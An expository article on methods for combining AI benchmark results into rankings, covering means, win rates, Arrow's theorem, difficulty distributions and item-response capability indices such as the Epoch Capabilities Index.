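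Their formula for generality is the expected result on a task drawn from a distribution Q. They show that averaging over n independent tasks reduces the error of the estimate by a factor of about √n, so a hundred tasks give an estimate about ten times as precise as one task does. This is a good reason to test widely, but the estimate is of the average over Q, and the tester still has to choose Q. By this formula, model A is more general than model B if 70% of Q is coding, but less general if half of it is. Dhar and colleagues ask for a "diverse and representative" sample of tasks, but a sample can be representative only of a particular population of tasks.

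They add a second measure, adapted from Hernández-Orallo, which rates a model as more general if its successes lie close together on a scale of difficulty. As written, their formula favours weak models. A model that solves everything up to difficulty 1 and nothing harder gets a generality score about 32 times that of one that solves everything up to difficulty 10. Hernández-Orallo's original formula gives both models the highest possible generality, and a separate capability score measures the difference between them.

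### Arithmetic and geometric means

Even when the tasks and their weights are fixed, the method of combining scores can change which model ranks higher. Suppose one model scores 90 and 40 on two equally weighted tasks, and another scores 62 on both. The first model is ahead on the arithmetic mean, 65 to 62, but the second is ahead on the geometric mean (the square root of the product of the two scores), 62 to 60.

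Each mean suits a different kind of use. If each job is equally likely to be either task, the uneven model completes 65% of jobs and the even one 62%, matching their arithmetic means. If every job requires both tasks and the successes are independent, the uneven model completes 0.9 × 0.4 = 36% and the even one 0.62 × 0.62 = 38%. The geometric mean ranks the models in the same order as these products.

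If one model scores at least as high as another on every task, it never falls behind under either mean, because raising a task score never lowers the total. Switching between the two means can reverse the models' order only when each model beats the other on at least one task.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, applies this criticism to the ten-domain score. An arithmetic mean lets strong mathematics make up for having no long-term memory, and he thinks a system with such a gap should not count as general. He uses a family of averages with an adjustable exponent p:

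mean = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + sₙ^p) / n)^(1/p)

With p = 1 this is the arithmetic mean. As p approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, at −1 it is the harmonic mean, and as p falls further it approaches the lowest score. Fourati averages the results over all values of p from −1 to 1 and calls for reporting that figure alongside the arithmetic mean.

| | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean (p = 1) | 27 | 58 |
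| p = 0.5 | 16 | 50 |
| Geometric mean (p = 0) | 0 | 16 |
| Harmonic mean (p = −1) | 0 | 0 |
| Coherence-based score | 7 | 24 |

(Fourati gives GPT-5 an arithmetic mean of 58, one point above the total in Hendrycks and colleagues' table.)

The order of the models stays the same, as dominance guarantees, but GPT-5 no longer looks more than halfway to human level. The coherence-based score also rises sharply when the weakest ability improves. Fourati imagines a successor to GPT-5 that improves only in long-term memory storage, from 0 to 30%. That adds 3 points to the arithmetic mean but raises the geometric mean from 16 to about 54.

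This sensitivity is also a weakness. The geometric mean of a list that contains a zero is zero, so GPT-5 should score 0 rather than 16. It scores 16 because Fourati replaces zeros with 10⁻⁶ to avoid this. A replacement a thousand times smaller would have halved the score to 8.

The score also depends on how abilities are grouped. Each domain contains several narrower abilities, which Hendrycks and colleagues add up. When Fourati combines them with a weighted geometric mean, GPT-5's reasoning score drops from 70% to 19%, and its visual and auditory scores drop almost to zero. With a geometric mean, splitting a domain more finely will usually produce more zeros and lower the score, even though the model's abilities are the same.

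Fourati supports his measure by comparing it with other tests. GPT-5 scored 10% or 18% on ARC-AGI-2, depending on the version, which is closer to its coherence-based score of 24% than to 58%. This is weak support, because a percentage on ARC-AGI-2 depends on how hard its designers made the puzzles. Harder puzzles would have made an even lower figure look right.

Hendrycks and colleagues largely accept the concern about gaps. They warn that a system that cannot store memories could score 90% overall and still be badly impaired by what amounts to amnesia. They advise publishing all ten domain scores next to the total.

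### Win rates

Every kind of mean assumes that scores on different tests are comparable, but they often aren't. If models range from 10% to 90% on one test and from 78% to 82% on another, the first test will decide nearly every ranking based on their average, even if both tests are weighted equally. *Vote'n'Rank* (Rofin, Mikhailov et al., 2022) proposes treating benchmarks as an election instead, using rules from voting theory.

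The most common rule of this kind is the mean win rate, which Stanford's HELM suite of language model tests uses. A model's win rate is the share of its comparisons with other models, across all the benchmarks, that it wins, so it depends only on the order of the models on each benchmark.

The drawback is that a model's win rate depends on which other models are on the list. Suppose A beats B on two benchmarks of three. A's win rate is 2/3 and B's is 1/3. Then two more models, C and D, join the list:

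| Place | Benchmark 1 | Benchmark 2 | Benchmark 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | A | A | B |
| 2nd | B | B | C |
| 3rd | C | C | D |
| 4th | D | D | A |

Each model now has nine comparisons, against three opponents on three benchmarks. A wins all six on the first two benchmarks and none on the third, so its win rate stays at 2/3. B wins two on each of the first two benchmarks and all three on the third, so its win rate rises to 7/9. B now scores higher than A, although A still beats B on the same two benchmarks.

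Similar reversals occur with real models. *Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) ranked 15 models on the history questions in MMLU, a multiple-choice test with 57 subjects. The ranking combined each model's ranks for accuracy, response time and answer length, and Claude 3 Opus came third. When Llama 2 was added, which was less accurate than all 15, Claude 3 Opus fell to fifth, behind Qwen 1.5 and GPT-3.5. The paper found such reversals in 44 of the 57 subjects.

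Win rates do have the practical advantage of being hard to cheat. In *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026) calculated how many tasks a developer would have to include in a model's training data to take it to the top of a leaderboard. On BIG-Bench Hard, with 24 tasks and 4,507 models, the median was 22 tasks under the mean win rate and 13 under the arithmetic mean. With an average, a large gain on one task can make up for losses elsewhere, but a win rate gives no extra credit for winning by a wide margin. The calculation assumes that training on a task makes the model first on that task without affecting the others, so the real numbers could differ.

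### Arrow's theorem

No cleverer voting rule can avoid all of these problems. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that, with at least three candidates and at least two voters, no method of turning the voters' rankings into one overall ranking can meet four conditions together. With models as candidates and tasks as voters, the conditions are:

- The method gives a consistent ranking for every possible combination of task rankings.
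- If A is above B on every task, A is above B overall.
- The overall order of A and B depends only on their order on each task, and other models make no difference.
- No single task decides the overall order regardless of the rest.

Win rates violate the third condition. Majority voting between each pair of models satisfies it but can produce a cycle instead of a ranking. On MMLU's logic questions, for example, GPT-4 beats Qwen 1.5 on two of the three measures, Qwen 1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on two, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on two, so none of the three ranks first.

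The theorem covers methods that use only the order of the models on each task, so it does not show, as is sometimes claimed, that no fair overall ranking is possible. An average uses the scores themselves, and adding model C to the list does not change the averages of A and B. An average can therefore meet a set of conditions that no voting rule can fully meet.

Averaging scores requires deciding how much a point on one task is worth on another. Suppose the coding test in the opening example had been marked out of 200 instead of 100. A's total would be 160 + 60 = 220 and B's would be 130 + 80 = 210, so A would win instead of B. Doubling the scale has the same effect as doubling the weight. Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that Arrow's impossibility result still holds when voters' scores have meaningful sizes but no common unit. Marking every test in percentages gives them a common range, but it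 doesn't establish that a point in coding is worth a point in translation. Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, add that equal marking favours whichever task is easier to improve on.

Arrow's first condition may also be stronger than a tester needs, because real results don't include every possible combination of rankings. In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko and colleagues look for patterns that make majority voting safe. In one such pattern, the models can be arranged in a line so that each measure ranks one model best and ranks the models on each side lower the further they are from it. This pattern held in every MMLU subject for 1,426 of the 3,486 combinations of models and measures they tried. A tester can check for the pattern before choosing a voting rule.

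Zhang and Hardt measured how unstable the rankings are in seven benchmarks that average scores and eleven that combine rankings into win rates. They defined diversity as how much a benchmark's tasks disagree about the order of the models, and sensitivity as how far the final ranking can move after a change that ought to be irrelevant. For win rates, they added weaker models to the list. For averages, they replaced some of a task's correct answers with random ones, which squeezes the scores together but should leave the models in the same order. The more diverse benchmarks were also more sensitive. When diversity was plotted against sensitivity, no benchmark did better than the straight line between one that repeats a single task and one that ranks models at random.

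Dominance helps explain the pattern. If one model scores higher than another on every task, it dominates, and no change of weights or rules can reverse their order. The more the tasks differ in how they rank the models, the more pairs of models have an order that depends on the weights. A benchmark that covers many different abilities, as a test of general capability should, tends to have many such pairs. Zhang and Hardt searched for the irrelevant changes that alter rankings the most, so everyday changes will usually move a ranking less than their figures suggest.

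### Weights from a stated purpose

One can reply that weights are arbitrary only for someone who doesn't know what the model is for. A company whose work is 70% coding and 30% translation can use those figures as weights and choose A. It doesn't need a universal distribution or a reference machine to decide.

The reply works well for a buyer like this, even one with only a rough idea of the workload. A's lead changes linearly with the weight on coding, so checking the two ends of a range is enough. If coding will make up between 60% and 80% of the work, A leads by 1 point at one end and by 8 at the other, so it leads everywhere in between. The purpose can also determine how to combine the scores. A company that needs the model to translate a specification and then write the program should multiply the chances of success instead of averaging them. If the purpose is to set a safety threshold,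 that can rule out an average altogether, since only the dangerous family of tasks matters.

Weighting tasks by the number of jobs ignores how much each job matters. If a mistranslated contract costs ten times as much as a failed program, the weights should reflect that. The tasks within each category need weights too. For example, coding includes both small bug fixes and redesigning a large system, and a model that scores 80 on the first may score much lower on the second. The right weights can also change once a model is in use. A company that buys A for its coding will probably send it more coding, so the old 70% figure will no longer describe the company's work.

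Choosing tasks to suit a particular purpose helps least with the question people most often bring to a leaderboard, which is whether one model is more capable than another in general. A public leaderboard's readers have many different purposes. Combining them into one ranking requires deciding how much each purpose counts, and the test results can't determine that. The operator can publish separate scores for each task so that readers can apply their own weights.

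## Why a score needs the difficulty of its tasks

A buyer who only needs a model for coding still has weights to choose, because coding tasks differ in difficulty. Suppose model P solves 85% of easy tasks and 40% of hard ones, while model Q solves 98% of easy tasks and 20% of hard ones. Their averages depend on the mix:

| Easy tasks in the test | P's score | Q's score |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 62.5 | 59.0 |
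| 80% | 76.0 | 82.4 |

Q has a higher average score than P when easy tasks make up more than about 61% of the test. A reader who saw only the averages couldn't tell what mix of easy and hard tasks produced them.

A benchmark's share of easy questions is often a side effect of how its designers pick questions, rather than a deliberate choice. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) points out that designers pick questions that cover a range of difficulty, are clear and have answers a marker can check, rather than drawing them at random from everything they could ask in a field.

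### When success curves cross

Dominance applies to levels of difficulty as it does to tasks. The ranking of two models stays the same for every mix of easy and hard tasks only if their curves of success rate against difficulty don't cross.

One-parameter logistic curves never cross because they all have the same slope. If two models' curves have different slopes, they cross exactly once. The model with the flatter curve does worse on tasks easier than the crossing point and better on harder ones.

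Two models from late 2025 may show why a score needs the difficulty of its tasks. METR measures difficulty by how long a task takes a human, and fits each model's results with a curve that has its own slope. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*, Opus 4.5 had a 50% chance of success on tasks of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% chance on tasks of 27 minutes. For OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR put the 50% point much lower, at 2 hours 42 minutes, but the 80% point slightly higher, at 32 minutes.

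Logistic curves through these points cross at about 46 minutes, where both models succeed about 75% of the time. On 15-minute tasks, Codex-Max would lead by 88% to 85%, and on four-hour tasks, Opus would lead by 53% to 42%. But the crossing could easily be due to chance, because METR's range for Codex-Max's 50% point runs from 75 to 350 minutes, while the two models' 80% points differ by only five minutes.

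### The benchmark as a distribution of difficulty

Sun and colleagues write the score as an integral over difficulty:

score = ∫ s(z) dν(z)

Here z is difficulty, scaled from 0 for the easiest item to 1 for the hardest, s(z) is the success curve, and ν is the benchmark's distribution of difficulty. The integral is still the ordinary average, but a tester can replace ν with a target distribution, such as the mix of difficulty in a company's work, and see how much the average changes.

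For the gap between two models, the answer has a limit:

change in the gap ≤ L × W

W is the Wasserstein distance between the benchmark's distribution and the target, which is the smallest average distance the items would have to move along the difficulty scale to match the target. L is the fastest rate at which the gap between the models changes with difficulty. If one model leads by ten points at every difficulty, L is zero and no mismatch between the benchmark and the target can change its lead.

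For P and Q, if easy tasks are at 0 and hard ones at 1, and the gap changes steadily in between, L is 33, because P goes from 13 points behind to 20 points ahead. Changing the even mix to 80% easy tasks moves 30% of the items across the whole scale, so W is 0.3. The gap can then change by at most 33 × 0.3 = 9.9 points. It changes by exactly that much, from P leading by 3.5 points to Q leading by 6.4. Starting from the even mix, P is certain to stay ahead as long as W is below 3.5/33, or about 0.11.

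Sun and colleagues measured the mismatch W for 25 popular benchmarks, using an even spread of difficulty as the target. For most benchmarks, they estimated difficulty from the results of 12 models with 1.7 billion to 397 billion parameters. Ten of the 25 had a mismatch of at least 0.10. The highest was 0.178, for ScienceQA, a set of school science questions, and the lowest was 0.036, for CORE-Bench Hard, which asks agents to reproduce published research. For comparison, a benchmark with every item at the midpoint of the difficulty scale would have a mismatch of 0.25.

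### Gaps in the scale

A benchmark can also have gaps, or stretches of difficulty with no items. Developers who use a benchmark to check whether training is working can miss improvements because of these gaps. If a model improves only over a range no wider than the largest gap, the whole improvement might fall inside that gap. Sun and colleagues prove that in this worst case no statistical test can do better than chance, however often the developer repeats the benchmark. If the range is wider than the largest gap, it must contain at least one item, and enough repeats will reveal the improvement.

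Eight of the 25 benchmarks had a gap of at least 0.10. The largest gap in AIME24, a set of 30 problems from a 2024 American mathematics competition, was 0.179. A model could in principle go from never solving problems to always solving them across nearly 18% of the difficulty scale without gaining a point. Having many problems doesn't guarantee small gaps, since HumanEval has 164 programming problems and a gap of 0.165. Real improvements probably aren't confined to a gap, because a model that gets better at problems of medium difficulty will usually get better at slightly easier and harder ones too, which raises its score.

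To fill the gaps, Sun and colleagues built BenchFill, which has a language model rewrite existing questions. The target difficulty is the midpoint of a gap, and the model writes four new versions of each of the four questions closest to it. The 12 models then attempt every version with a valid answer, and their results determine its difficulty. Versions near the target are rewritten in the next round, for up to eight rounds, and people check the final choice.

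BenchFill added three questions to each of eight benchmarks, which reduced the combined length of their three largest difficulty gaps by 33% on average. Perfectly placed questions would have reduced it by 35%, while rewriting the same number of questions without using earlier results as a guide reduced it by 18%. BenchFill is clearly good at hitting a chosen difficulty, but the evidence for its value would be stronger if a filled benchmark detected a real training gain that the original had missed.

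### Whether an even spread is neutral

Sun and colleagues justify the even spread with a proof. Suppose one model is better by a known amount on average across the scale, but nobody knows at which difficulties. Any uneven spread gives some part of the scale less weight, and the advantage might lie mostly there. Only the even spread is certain to preserve the average advantage. They offer the even spread as a default for testers with no particular use in mind, and say a known purpose should take precedence.

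The proof takes the difficulty scale as given, but the scale is an estimate and can be stretched without changing any prediction. For example, we can replace each difficulty z with its square root and redraw the success curves to match. The old midpoint moves from 0.5 to 0.71, so an even spread on the new scale puts 71% of its weight on the old easier half. Suppose P and Q have their earlier success rates on the two halves. P leads 62.5 to 59 with an even spread on the old scale, but Q leads about 75 to 72 with an even spread on the new one. The tasks and results are the same in both cases, and they give no reason to consider either scale more neutral.

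The ends of the scale can move too. If a large benchmark's questions are spread perfectly evenly in difficulty, adding one question twice as far from the easiest as the previous hardest was puts all the others in the lower half of the scale. The mismatch then rises from 0 to about 0.25, more than any of the 25 benchmarks had.

The difficulty assigned to the hardest questions is also partly a guess. If no model solves a question, the results show only that it is too hard for all of them. The estimate stays finite because Sun and colleagues assume in advance that difficulties follow a bell curve. Their estimates hardly changed when they varied this assumption, but they tried only other bell curves. By the my-scale-or-yours standard, a bell curve is uneven: 500 questions that followed one exactly would have a mismatch of about 0.12. A figure slightly above 0.10 may therefore mean only that most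 questions are of medium difficulty.

The warnings are also in tension with the method behind them. Sun and colleagues estimate difficulty with one-parameter curves, which never cross. If real models followed those curves exactly, no mix of tasks could reverse the models' order, and an improvement would show up at every difficulty. But real models depart from the curves. On AIME24, the weaker of two models did better than the stronger one in 4% of question-by-question comparisons, and on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, it did so in 26%. Some of these reversals must be noise, because each model answered each MedQA question only four times.

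Still, evening out the mix of difficulty seems to help in practice. Sun and colleagues removed questions from eight mathematics benchmarks to bring each closer to an even spread of difficulty, then compared each benchmark's ranking of the 12 models with the models' average ranking on the other seven. The average rank correlation rose from 0.890 to 0.930, while removing questions at random raised it only to 0.895. About 60% of the total gain came from one benchmark, Minerva-Math, and three of the eight didn't improve.

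### Range against precision

A question is most informative about a model that has a 50% chance of solving it. With a fixed number of questions, a tester who covers a wider range of difficulty can therefore measure models at more levels, but measures each model less precisely.

The standard error, the typical size of the chance error in an estimate, shows how much is at stake. Under the one-parameter curve it is about 1/√(sum of p(1 − p)), where p is the model's chance of success on each question. For two tests of 100 questions, this gives:

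| Model's capability | All questions at difficulty 0 | Questions spread evenly from −4 to 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| 2 | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.40 |
| 6 | 2.01 | 0.82 |

At capability 0, the wider test would need about 207 questions to be as precise as the narrow one. At capability 4, the wider test's error is only about half the narrow test's. A model of capability 6 gets nearly everything right on the narrow test, so that test's estimate of its capability has a large error. This is a ceiling effect, and a floor effect is the same problem with tasks that are too hard.

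*The Benchmark Ceiling* argues that much of a benchmark's power to separate the strongest models comes from a small group of hard items that remain unsolved for a long time. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) examines a cheaper kind of test that keeps only tasks with pass rates between 30% and 70%. Keeping the easiest tasks instead worked surprisingly well, because the easiest tasks on a hard benchmark are often in that middle range, as all of them were on CORE-Bench Hard and SciCode. On a benchmark with mostly easy tasks, the middle range preserved the ranking better, with a rank correlation 0.078 higher. Pass rates rise as models improve, so a test limited to the middle range will need new tasks sooner than one with a wider range of difficulty.

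Ceilings can also make ordinary progress look like a change in what models are good at. Suppose a model's capability rises from 1 to 3. On tasks of difficulty −2, its success rate rises from 95% to 99%, and on tasks of difficulty 2 it rises from 27% to 73%. Nearly all the visible gain is on hard tasks, even though the curve has moved along the scale without changing shape.

In *CurveShift*, Meng, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that this accounts for most of the apparent shift of gains towards longer tasks in METR's data. One-parameter curves with rising capability largely reproduced the shift. They then looked for a real change in the curve's shape in LiveCodeBench, a set of 1,055 competitive programming problems that people had labelled easy, medium or hard before any model attempted them. The models write their programs without an agent scaffold, so better scaffolds can't explain an improvement.

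Meng and colleagues estimated the capability of 66 models from the easy and medium problems alone, then compared those estimates with results on the hard problems. Models released since September 2024, when OpenAI introduced its reasoning model o1-preview, did better on the hard problems than the estimates predicted. The difference was about 0.40 in log-odds, enough to raise a success rate from 18% to 25%. If an older and a newer model had the same results on easy and medium problems, we would therefore expect the newer one to do better on hard ones.

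The estimate assumes that hard problems don't separate strong models from weak ones more sharply than other problems do. If they do, ordinary growth in capability explains part of the gain. The finding also covers only competitive programming, but it is better evidence for a change of shape than the METR pattern was.

### Capability and generality from one curve

Two numbers can describe a success curve better than one. Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021), in *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*, use one for how far up the difficulty scale a system gets and another for how consistently it solves the tasks below that point. With h for difficulty and ψ(h) for the share of tasks the system solves at that difficulty, the formulas are

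capability Ψ = ∫ ψ(h) dh

M = ∫ h × ψ(h) dh

spread S = √(2M − Ψ²)

generality Γ = 1/S

Capability, Ψ, is the area under the curve. M is larger when the successes are on harder tasks. If a system solves every task up to its capability and none harder, 2M equals Ψ², so the spread is zero and generality is infinite. Moving any of its successes from easy tasks to hard ones increases the spread and lowers generality.

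The table shows the results of the formulas for tasks with difficulties from 0 to 10. For P and Q, the easy tasks are the lower half of that range and the hard tasks are the upper half.

| System | Capability | Spread | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solves everything up to 5, nothing harder | 5 | 0 | infinite |
| Solves half the tasks at every difficulty | 5 | 5 | 0.20 |
| Solves nothing up to 5, everything harder | 5 | 7.1 | 0.14 |
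| P | 6.25 | 3.5 | 0.29 |
| Q | 5.9 | 2.2 | 0.46 |

P is more capable and Q is more general, so a task's difficulty predicts Q's result more reliably than P's. The capability values equal the models' scores on the even mix divided by ten, because capability is measured as an area, which gives equal lengths of the difficulty scale equal weight. Stretching the scale can therefore reverse the order of P and Q on capability too.

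Generality can in principle be measured without sorting tasks by subject, because a specialist should fail easy tasks outside its specialty, which would lower the left end of its curve. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues tested this by having 48 people and 12 computer programs find the missing or next letter in a series. Two programs built around arithmetic progressions had high capability but lower generality than most of the people. They solved some difficult series of the kind they were designed for but failed simple ones with other patterns.

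This generality is different from the general factor that psychologists find in human test results. A general factor is a pattern across a population, in which people who do well on one test tend to do well on others. It requires differences between people, so a group with identical results would have no general factor, though each member would still have a success curve and a generality. A population with a strong general factor can still include a few extreme specialists. Conversely, when 496 people solved mazes, no single factor explained more than about 12% of the variation, but some individuals had very high generality.

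Population measures are especially awkward for AI because anyone can copy a program. Adding a thousand copies of a specialist to the data could completely change the general factor, but it wouldn't change any other system's generality, provided that the difficulty scale didn't come from the population's results.

Capability and generality both depend on the choice of difficulty scale. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues analysed 419 programs that classify iris flowers by species. When difficulty was the share of a flower's ten closest matches that belonged to other species, a neural network had the highest capability. When difficulty was the number of steps a decision tree needed to classify the flower, the highest was a linear discriminant, a much simpler statistical method. A poor scale can also make a consistent system look erratic. Rats in a smell-memory test had low generality when difficulty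 was the number of odours to remember, either because the rats were inconsistent or because the number of odours was a poor guide to what they found hard.

The three usual ways of assigning difficulty each make it depend on something different. Difficulty estimated from models' results depends on which models are in the pool. *RankLLM* (2026), for example, classed 58% of questions as "overly easy" when its pool contained only large models. Difficulty measured in human working time depends on who did the tasks and how experienced they were. Difficulty rated by the abilities a task demands depends on the chosen list of abilities and the rules for rating them.

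## Difficulty estimated from models' results

GPT-5 mini, a small version of OpenAI's GPT-5, scored 78% on OTIS Mock AIME and 19% on FrontierMath, according to Epoch AI. Both are mathematics benchmarks, so FrontierMath is presumably much harder, but working out how much harder takes more effort. We could use the success curve to calculate each benchmark's difficulty from the model's capability, or the capability from the difficulties, but usually we know neither. We can estimate both together, though, when several models have been tested on overlapping sets of benchmarks.

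### A table with gaps

Suppose three models have each taken some of three benchmarks:

| | Benchmark 1 | Benchmark 2 | Benchmark 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 73% | 27% | – |
| Model B | – | 73% | 27% |
| Model C | – | – | 73% |

A and B have the same average, 50%, and A and C have no benchmark in common. On the simplest logistic curve, a score of 73% means that the model's capability is 1 above the benchmark's difficulty, and 27% means that it is 1 below. If we call the difficulty of benchmark 1 zero, the rest follows one step at a time:

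- A's 73% on benchmark 1 puts A's capability at 1.
- A's 27% on benchmark 2 puts that benchmark's difficulty at 2.
- B's 73% on benchmark 2 puts B's capability at 3.
- B's 27% on benchmark 3 puts that benchmark's difficulty at 4.
- C's 73% on benchmark 3 puts C's capability at 5.

B is therefore 2 units more capable than A, even though their average scores are equal, and C is 4 units more capable than A, although they never took the same test. The same values also predict the scores missing from the table. For example, A should score about 5% on benchmark 3, because its capability is 3 units below that benchmark's difficulty.

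All of this depends on model B, because only B's results connect benchmark 3 to the other two. Without them, we could add 10 to both C's capability and benchmark 3's difficulty without changing any prediction.

The five scores here determine five unknown values, so they can't contradict each other. A sixth score, for C on benchmark 2, would test the fit, which predicts about 95%. If C got 88% instead, no set of values would match all six scores, and the fit would need a rule for choosing values that match them approximately.

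### Capability, difficulty and slope

Benchmarks also differ in how quickly scores rise as models improve. Ho and colleagues therefore give each benchmark a slope as well as a difficulty:

expected score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope, which test theorists call its discrimination. σ is the logistic function used for the success curve, so the expected score is 50% when C equals D, whatever the slope. The larger α is, the narrower the range of capability over which scores rise from near 0 to near 100%.

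The slope of a whole benchmark's curve mostly reflects how much its questions vary in difficulty. If every question has difficulty 0 and follows the simplest curve, a model of capability 2 scores 88%. If half the questions have difficulty −3 and half have difficulty 3, the same model gets nearly all the easy ones and about 27% of the hard ones, or 63% overall. A model of capability 0 scores 50% on both benchmarks. The mixed benchmark therefore has a much flatter curve, even though each of its questions separates strong models from weak ones just as well.

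### Fitting 1,324 scores

Ho and colleagues fitted the equation to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the 6,802 scores there would be if every model had taken every benchmark. They left out any model with results on three or fewer benchmarks, because such models do little to connect one benchmark with another.

The fit estimates 179 capabilities, 38 difficulties and 38 slopes. It starts with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1, predicts all the scores, and compares them with the real ones. It then adjusts the values to minimize the sum of the squared errors, which takes a few seconds. Squaring makes one error of 20 points count as much as four errors of 10.

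The fit also includes a small penalty for extreme values, called regularisation. Without it, a model that scored 100% on every test would have no finite capability estimate, because a higher value would always fit its results slightly better.

GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting came out at 2.65, OpenAI's o3 at 2.51 and the original GPT-4 at 1.60. Later models generally came out higher, even though the fit uses no information about release dates or training compute. This is a useful but modest check, since almost any sensible way of combining the scores would put GPT-5 above GPT-4.

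### Choosing a zero and a unit

The scores alone don't determine all of these values. As on the simple success curve, the zero is arbitrary. The unit is arbitrary too, because doubling every capability and difficulty while halving every slope leaves each product α(C − D) unchanged. Statisticians call these values not identifiable, meaning that many different sets of them lead to exactly the same predictions.

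Ho and colleagues remove this freedom by setting the difficulty of WinoGrande, an older test of common-sense reasoning, to 0 and its slope to 1. That leaves 253 values to estimate from the 1,324 scores, or about five scores per value. The estimates hardly changed when they used other benchmarks as the reference.

GPT-5's score of 2.65 therefore puts it 2.65 units above the difficulty of WinoGrande, where the unit comes from WinoGrande's slope. Few people would find that informative, so Ho and colleagues suggest comparing gaps between familiar models instead. For example, o1-mini at its high reasoning setting scored 2.16, about halfway from GPT-4 to GPT-5, and it would still be about halfway with any other choice of zero and unit. Ho and colleagues also convert their scale into time horizons, which are easier to picture.

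### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI publishes a regularly updated version of this scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It used 41 benchmarks in mid-2026, according to the index's *Overview*. The index sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, much as Celsius sets the freezing and boiling points of water at 0 and 100.

In November 2026, Epoch AI replaced its earlier fitting method with a Bayesian one. The equation is the same, but the new method estimates the range of values that are plausible given the scores, instead of one best set. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, it starts from very wide ranges for capability and difficulty and produces thousands of complete sets of values. Sets that fit the scores better appear more often. A model's published index value is its average over these sets, and the range around it leaves out the top and bottom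 5%. The two anchor models have no range because they define the scale.

Barry (2026) explains in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* that Epoch AI made the change to get better-justified ranges and to compare models directly. Models are hard to compare from their ranges alone. For example, Epoch AI has put o3 between 145.3 and 148.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro between 142.6 and 147.3, but the overlap doesn't show how likely it is that o3 is more capable. With thousands of sets of values, Epoch AI can estimate that likelihood by counting how often one model is above the other.

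Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the change moved the scores of models stronger than GPT-4 by only about 1 point on average. They also report that Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November, set a record of 174, beating GPT-6 Astra's previous record of 169. That 5-point gap equals about four months of progress at the rate of 14 points a year that Epoch AI measured for the leading models since September 2024.

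### From an index value to test scores

An index value becomes a prediction when we combine it with a benchmark's difficulty and slope. Epoch AI gives the example of two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, has a slope of 0.08, and ARC-AGI, the first version of the ARC puzzles, has a slope of 0.21. For a model at 150, such as GPT-5, the expected scores are

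WeirdML: σ(0.08 × (150 − 145.4)) = σ(0.37) = 59%

ARC-AGI: σ(0.21 × (150 − 145.4)) = σ(0.97) = 72%

The first three rows below are Epoch AI's own figures, and the last two use the same formula with the rounded slopes:

| Index value | Expected on WeirdML | Expected on ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 (GPT-5) | 59% | 72% |
| 169 (GPT-6 Astra) | 87% | 99.3% |
| 174 (Claude Fable 5.2) | 91% | 99.8% |

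A model's expected score rises from 20% to 80% over about 13 index points on ARC-AGI and about 35 on WeirdML. ARC-AGI is the better test for telling apart two models near 145 on the index. It barely separates the two leading models, whose expected scores differ by half a percentage point on ARC-AGI and by about four on WeirdML.

### The same order on every benchmark

In METR's fits each model has its own slope, so the curves of two models can cross. Here each benchmark has a slope, α, that is the same for every model. If α is positive, as the Bayesian version requires, a model with a higher C has a higher α(C − D), and so a higher expected score, on every benchmark. The curves therefore cannot cross, and the equation assumes dominance between every pair of models with different capabilities.

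Real models break this assumption. Epoch AI also calculates index values from the benchmarks of a single subject, on the same scale as the general index. A model with a mathematics value of 170 does as well on mathematics as one would expect from a model with a general value of 170. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives Claude Fable 5.1 a general value of 164 and Astra 166, which Epoch AI later revised to 169. Astra reached 170 on mathematics, a record at the time, but Fable 5.1 led on software engineering by 167 to 164.

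In November, Bogaart and colleagues put the probability that Astra is more capable than Fable 5.1 at 99%, even though Fable led in software and Artificial Analysis had the two models tied. They assumed that each model has a single capability and that the chosen benchmarks measure it. They accounted for noise in the scores and for missing scores, but not for the possibility that one model is more capable in software and the other in mathematics. A software company therefore shouldn't take the 99% to mean that Astra is almost certainly the better choice.

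The assumption disadvantages specialised models most. Epoch AI acknowledges that a highly specialised model may get a low index value despite being very capable in its field.

### How well the number predicts

Ho and colleagues used R² to measure how closely the predicted scores matched the actual ones. An R² of 1 means the predictions are perfect, and 0 means they are no better than predicting the benchmark's average score for every model. The average R² was 0.71 for benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 0.81 for those with more than 40. Both averages exclude the benchmarks with the fewest scores, which provide the least data for the fit.

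They also ran a ten-fold cross-validation, which tests the fit on scores it was not fitted to. The R² over all the scores together was 0.86, which is higher partly because it also reflects differences in difficulty between benchmarks. The typical error, calculated from their mean squared error, was about 10 percentage points. A straight line cut off at 0 and 100% predicted the scores just as well as the S-shaped curve, so the accuracy doesn't depend on the exact curve.

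This is a good result for one number per model. It is enough to separate models that are a year or two apart, which is most of what a long-run chart needs, but it is less impressive at the frontier. One index point changes the expected score by at most 2 percentage points on WeirdML and about 5 on ARC-AGI. If the live index's errors are similar in size, a typical error on WeirdML is as large as the effect of Fable 5.2's 5-point lead over Astra. The index can rank models that close together only by pooling many benchmarks, which works best when the errors are independent.

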